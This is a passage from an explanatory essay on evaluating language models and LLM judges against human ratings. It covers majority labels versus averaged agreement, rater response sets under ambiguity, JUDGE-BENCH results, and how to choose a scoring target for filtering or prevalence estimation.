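| Average share of people who agree with its answers | 75.9% | 73.1% |

System B scores higher when the target is the majority's answer, because a contested statement counts as much as a clear one. System A scores higher when the evaluator compares each answer with each person's and averages the results. Under averaging, going against a 95% majority reduces a system's agreement on that statement from 95% to 5%, while going against a 55% majority reduces it only from 55% to 45%.

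The number of raters can also change which system ranks first. System B's lead depends on the labels reflecting the majority view of the whole population. With five raters per statement, their majority would match the population's on only 59% of the contested statements, and System A would lead by about 2.5 points on average.

Small reversals in ranking also occur in real data. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of common sense, Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-5 on consensus but lower on awareness.

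The most direct evidence on this question concerns LLM judges. An evaluator usually tests several judges against human ratings, then uses the best one to score other systems. If the evaluator picks the wrong judge because of the choice of target, every later ranking may be less accurate.

### Choosing one answer when several seem reasonable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the usual test goes wrong before anyone aggregates the ratings. Raters normally have to pick one answer even if they find several reasonable. A rater who thinks Ash could equally well feel relieved or proud after the retake must still choose one, so the dataset records a preference the rater never had.

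An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguishes two reasons an item may lack a single correct answer. The item is ambiguous if it gives too little context, and the task is vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. Both problems can affect plausibility ratings, since a sentence may have two meanings and the instructions may not say how likely an event must be to count as plausible.

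Guerdan and colleagues call the answers that a rater finds reasonable the rater's response set. In their model, a recorded answer comes about in three steps:

1. The rater has a stable response set, made up of the answers they would accept whenever they took enough care.
2. Errors may alter this set. The rater might overlook one reading of the sentence, for example.
3. The rater picks one answer from the set that results.

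In symbols:

O = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of raters with each stable response set. E gives the chance that an error turns one set into another, and F gives the chance that a rater with a particular set picks each answer. O is the resulting share of recorded answers.

Take the earlier claim that making blood donation free will help promote primary care. Suppose 30% of people accept only the answer "plausible", 30% accept only "implausible", and 40% notice both readings of "free" and accept either answer. Nobody makes an error. If those who accept either answer choose "plausible" three times in four, 60% of the recorded answers will be "plausible" (30% + 0.75 × 40%).

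Now suppose that Judge C, an LLM judge, has the same response sets as the people but resolves "both" to "plausible" only one time in four. It answers "plausible" 40% of the time (30% + 0.25 × 40%). The people's majority label is "plausible" and the judge's is "implausible", although they find the same answers reasonable. Judge D never accepts both answers, but its recorded answers match the people's.

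| | Accepts only "plausible" | Accepts only "implausible" | Accepts both | Answers "plausible" when forced | Accepts "implausible" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge C | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge D | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

If we compare majority labels, Judge C is wrong and Judge D is right. But suppose a publisher wants to remove any claim that at least half of readers could reasonably call implausible. Since 70% of people accept "implausible" as an answer, the claim should go. Judge C would remove it and Judge D would keep it, so Judge C makes the right decision for this publisher.

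Errors distort the recorded answers further. If a quarter of the people who would accept both answers overlook the reading that makes the claim implausible, the recorded share of "plausible" answers rises from 60% to 62.5%.

An evaluator who has only the recorded answers can't tell whether a 60/40 split comes from people like those in the table or from people who, like Judge D, each accept only one answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets are recoverable only if the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable.

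This model also makes repeated ratings harder to interpret, because a person who accepts both answers may choose "plausible" today and "implausible" in two weeks without changing their view. In the three-part model of a rating, that change would count as momentary error. Some of the inconsistency in *Consistency is Key* could arise this way, so an evaluator who repeats ratings should let people mark every answer they accept.

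### When the usual test picks the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. For each item, they told each judge ten times to choose one answer and ten times to choose every reasonable answer. They then checked how well different measures of agreement with people identified the best judge for each of two uses, filtering out unwanted text and estimating how common a property is.

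The judges resolved ambiguity very differently. For example, when a judge chose the negative answer about a summary's fluency, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

In the toxicity task, which used online comments, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. But Mistral Small was the best judge for filtering, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. In the version published at NeurIPS, Guerdan and colleagues used nine models and found that the usual method could select a judge up to 31% worse than the one their own method selected.

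Their method compares the share of people who accept each answer with the share of the judge's response sets that contain it, and adds up the squared differences. In the blood donation example, Judge C's error is 0 and Judge D's is (0.7 − 0.6)² + (0.7 − 0.4)², or 0.10. The researchers selected better judges with this measure than with any of the alternatives, at every level of ambiguity they tried. The results were almost as good when they estimated the response sets from ordinary ratings plus 100 items with both kinds of rating.

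However, the researchers had no response sets from people, because the existing datasets recorded only forced choices. They instead assumed various chances that a person who had chosen one answer would also have accepted the other, using the range they had measured in the judges. The 30% and 31% figures therefore show how badly the usual method could fail if people's views matched these assumptions, not how often it fails in practice. They are also among the worst results. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the usual method and the estimation job favored the same judge, at least assuming people had no second answer in mind.

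### From toxicity to plausibility

The mechanism applies to plausibility ratings as well as toxicity ratings, because a rater can find more than one answer reasonable in both, but the size of the effect may be quite different. Having to choose one answer discards little of a rater's opinion if they hesitate between a 3 and a 4 on a five-point plausibility scale, but much more if they see two opposite meanings in a story and hesitate between a 1 and a 5. The toxicity result is therefore a better guide to yes-or-no plausibility questions and deliberately ambiguous stories than to ordinary sentences rated on a graded scale.

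Three of the 11 tasks are closer to plausibility. Two are about whether one sentence follows from another, and the third is about which of two explanations for a story is more likely. Collecting response sets from people on these tasks would be useful, since the judges' own response patterns are a poor substitute.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason not to apply results about toxicity to plausibility. It compares 11 language models with human ratings in 20 datasets, together called JUDGE-BENCH. In two of the datasets, people rated conversations between humans. The instructions for one asked how plausible it was, from 1 to 5, that the last response belonged to the dialogue. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.66 and 0.69 in these two datasets. The estimated upper limits, based on how well single raters matched the pooled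 ratings, were 0.80 and 0.79.

On three sets of safety ratings, GPT-4o's kappa was between −0.20 and −0.24, worse than chance. The models often refused to answer these questions, and the researchers replaced refusals with random ratings. Random ratings would pull kappa towards zero, so they don't explain the negative values.

Among the six models with the most complete results, GPT-4o was the best judge on both dialogue datasets and the worst on all three safety datasets. An evaluator who chose a plausibility judge by its safety scores would have put the best candidate last. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse less, but this variation is a good reason to test a judge on the kind of rating it will give.

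The dialogue scores may also overstate how closely the models would agree with people about machine-written text. Both dialogue datasets contain human conversation, and the models generally agreed with people more closely on human-written text.

### Scores that depend on how much people agree

Judges usually look more accurate on items that people agree about. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* compared a judge's yes-or-no verdicts with the score that five raters chose most often. The judge's accuracy was about 0.76 when only two of the five chose that score, 0.80 when three or four did, and 0.93 when all five did, which happened on about a quarter of items.

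Some of this rise would appear even with a perfect judge. If a population splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, the majority of five randomly chosen people will match the population's majority 68% of the time. A judge that always gave the population's majority answer would therefore score 68% on such items and close to 100% on items that nearly everyone agrees about.

These verdicts concerned whether a model's reply had the same content as a human writer's reply. The raters also assessed whether each reply was a reasonable way to continue the conversation, which is closer to plausibility. On this question, the judges' ratings barely correlated with people's. Even when a judge received the same instructions as the raters, the correlation was only 0.08.

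The correlation is low partly because people rejected so few replies. They called well over three quarters of the models' replies reasonable, so a judge could agree with them most of the time by accepting everything. An evaluator would want to know whether the judge can identify the few bad replies, and high accuracy would be weak evidence of that.

In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain how a single score for a whole dataset can hide a judge's failures. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet as a judge on sentence pairs from MNLI, where five people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. The table gives alpha for agreement among the people, and for agreement between their majority label and Claude's.

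| Items | Share of items | Among people | Judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

When all five people gave an item the same label, the judge gave a different one 11% of the time, and it did so 20% of the time on SNLI, a similar collection. Over the whole dataset, the judge still seems to do as well as a person, because people's disagreements on the contested items lower the human score.

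A random labeller can benefit in the same way. If two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, a coin toss always matches one of them, so it agrees with them 50% on average, while they agree with each other 0%.

The comparison within each row of the table is less informative, because Elangovan and colleagues sorted the items by how much people agreed. Five identical labels always give an alpha of 1.00, and split votes always give a low one. The failures on unanimous items are better evidence, although they come from an older model whose prompts the researchers had not tuned. Newer judges may well do better, but the problem with the single overall score applies to any judge.

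The researchers also ran the judge 20 times on each item. Its answers agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.93 or higher, even on the items where people disagreed most. More runs would therefore not have corrected its mistakes or done much to reveal which items were contested.

Different models, however, tend to disagree on the texts that divide people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models and three doctoral students classify them. One task was to decide whether a text was about taxes. The researchers compared each model with one student at a time and called a text clear if the other two students agreed about it.

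In the seven studies where people agreed more, the models matched the remaining student on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models were nearly unanimous on texts where the students were unanimous. They disagreed more on texts that split the students, by about as much as if two of the 13 had dissented.

### Is the model wrong, or the label?

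A system may score low on contested items because it is wrong, because the label is wrong, or because the text allows more than one answer. Nakamura and colleagues point out that comparing a model with human labels cannot show which explanation is correct. Their models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, so they see little reason to assume that the human label is right whenever a model's answer differs from it.

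This argument is persuasive for tasks where raters apply a written definition, since a model and a person can both misapply it. It is weaker for plausibility, because if an evaluator wants to know what people find plausible, the test should measure their judgements. A label from three or five people can still misrepresent what the population thinks, but an accurate survey of the population would not, even if people are wrong about the geography, as in the bakery example.

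When raters split almost evenly on whether an item is plausible, the first explanation to consider should be the small number of raters. Adding raters would help most on items where the systems being compared give different answers, because the other items can't change the systems' ranking.

When a system's output differs from a label that people agree on, the system is more likely to be wrong. Claude 3 Sonnet's departures from unanimous labels are hard to explain by sampling alone, although a few of those labels may be mistaken. Systems can also make plain errors on contested items, such as the mistake about polygamy in Altinisik and colleagues' study.

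Raters sometimes disagree because the instructions are unclear. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, raters had to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. After the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the newer models' labels also matched the students' labels more closely, although those of two small older models matched less closely.

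The students were the paper's authors and classified the same texts a second time, so some of their improvement could come from memory or from having written the rules together. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the clearer rules helped. The rules may not have made the labels more accurate, however. The researchers warn that forcing every unclear text into one category can raise agreement while making the measurement worse.

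If people still disagree after an evaluator has clarified the instructions and recruited more raters, a low score against the majority label is weak evidence against the system. The evaluator can instead compare the system with the full distribution of ratings or with people's response sets.

### Judges that settle every ambiguity the same way

A judge also affects which answers developers come to treat as acceptable. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn about models that apply only one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. Users may then never learn that other meanings exist or that their case was borderline. If people reuse the model's labels as ground truth, that one meaning may become the standard for later systems. If many evaluators rely on similar models, the same alternative meanings could disappear everywhere.

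Suppose a developer has 100 replies, of which 30 are plausible on any reading, 30 are implausible on any reading and 40 are plausible on only one reading. A judge that marks all 40 mixed replies implausible will accept 30. People who accept any reply with a reasonable plausible reading would accept 70. If the developer trains a new system on the judge's choices, the system will learn to avoid replies like the 40 that only those people would accept.

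A judge that always labeled sentences "plausible" when raters disagreed would have the opposite fault and accept too much. People can find a sensible reading for surprisingly odd sentences, as the example of humor requiring a merger showed, but few users want replies they have to work to make sense of.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument with examples, and they did not measure how often judges narrow the range of acceptable text. They also accept that a model must often choose one meaning to be useful, and they exclude words with one clearly correct sense in context. Their warning therefore applies to a judge that accepts only drinks as the meaning of Emma's three shots, but not to one that rejects the sound of a bell as the meaning of "ring" in a story about jewelry.

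If every judge settles the mixed cases in the same way, they will agree perfectly but still exclude the same reasonable replies. An evaluator can check for this by asking people which answers they accept, then seeing whether the judge's mistakes on mixed cases all go in one direction.

### Matching the target to the use

Before ranking systems, an evaluator should decide whether a narrow majority should count as much as a broad one. If not, the average share of people who agree with each of a system's answers is a better score than the number of majority labels it matches. An answer key is better than either for facts such as a bakery's location. Scoring clear and contested items separately would show whether one system's lead depends on labels that another group of raters might reverse.

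How an evaluator converts a judge's output into a score can also affect a ranking. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean rating, weighted by the probability the judge gives each rating, consistently worked better than the single most likely rating. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another reply a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 1. The most likely rating is 3 for both, but the means are 3.8 and 2.2.

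When filtering texts, wrongly removing one is rarely as harmful as wrongly keeping one, or the reverse. A publisher of medical advice might remove a statement if even 20% of qualified readers could reasonably call it implausible, while a fiction website might remove one only if 90% could. Response sets suit filtering because they show how many people would accept each verdict, so the publisher can set the threshold. With forced choices, raters have already resolved the ambiguous cases according to their own habits.

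Estimating how common a fault is requires only an accurate total. A judge that wrongly flags 20 good replies and misses 20 bad ones still gets the total right, so a judge that estimates well may be poor at picking out individual bad replies. An evaluator who needs only the estimate should test the judge on how far its totals differ from those based on people's ratings.

When some texts have no clear label, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting the share of faulty texts as a range. The lower end counts only the clearly faulty texts, and the upper end also includes the ambiguous ones. If 100 of 1,000 replies are clearly implausible and 90 are ambiguous, the share of implausible replies is between 10% and 19%.

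To find the ambiguous texts without having people review every one, the researchers suggest looking for disagreement among several models and correcting the result with a random sample that people review. Suppose the models disagree about 5% of all replies. In a random sample of 100, they disagree about five, but people find nine ambiguous. The evaluator adds the difference of four percentage points to the 5% and estimates that 9% of all replies are ambiguous. The accuracy of the range still depends on how accurate the labels on the clear texts are, and a mistake that all the models share will not show up as disagreement. If a large share of the texts is ambiguous, the range may also be too wide to be useful.

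For a system that serves one reader, the best target is that reader's own judgement, with an answer key for matters of fact. Here too it helps to ask which answers the reader would accept. In the blood donation example, 40% of readers would pick "implausible" if forced to choose, but 70% would find that verdict reasonable. A system doesn't have to guess which of two acceptable answers a reader would pick, so it may need to know less about each person than a test based on forced choices implies.
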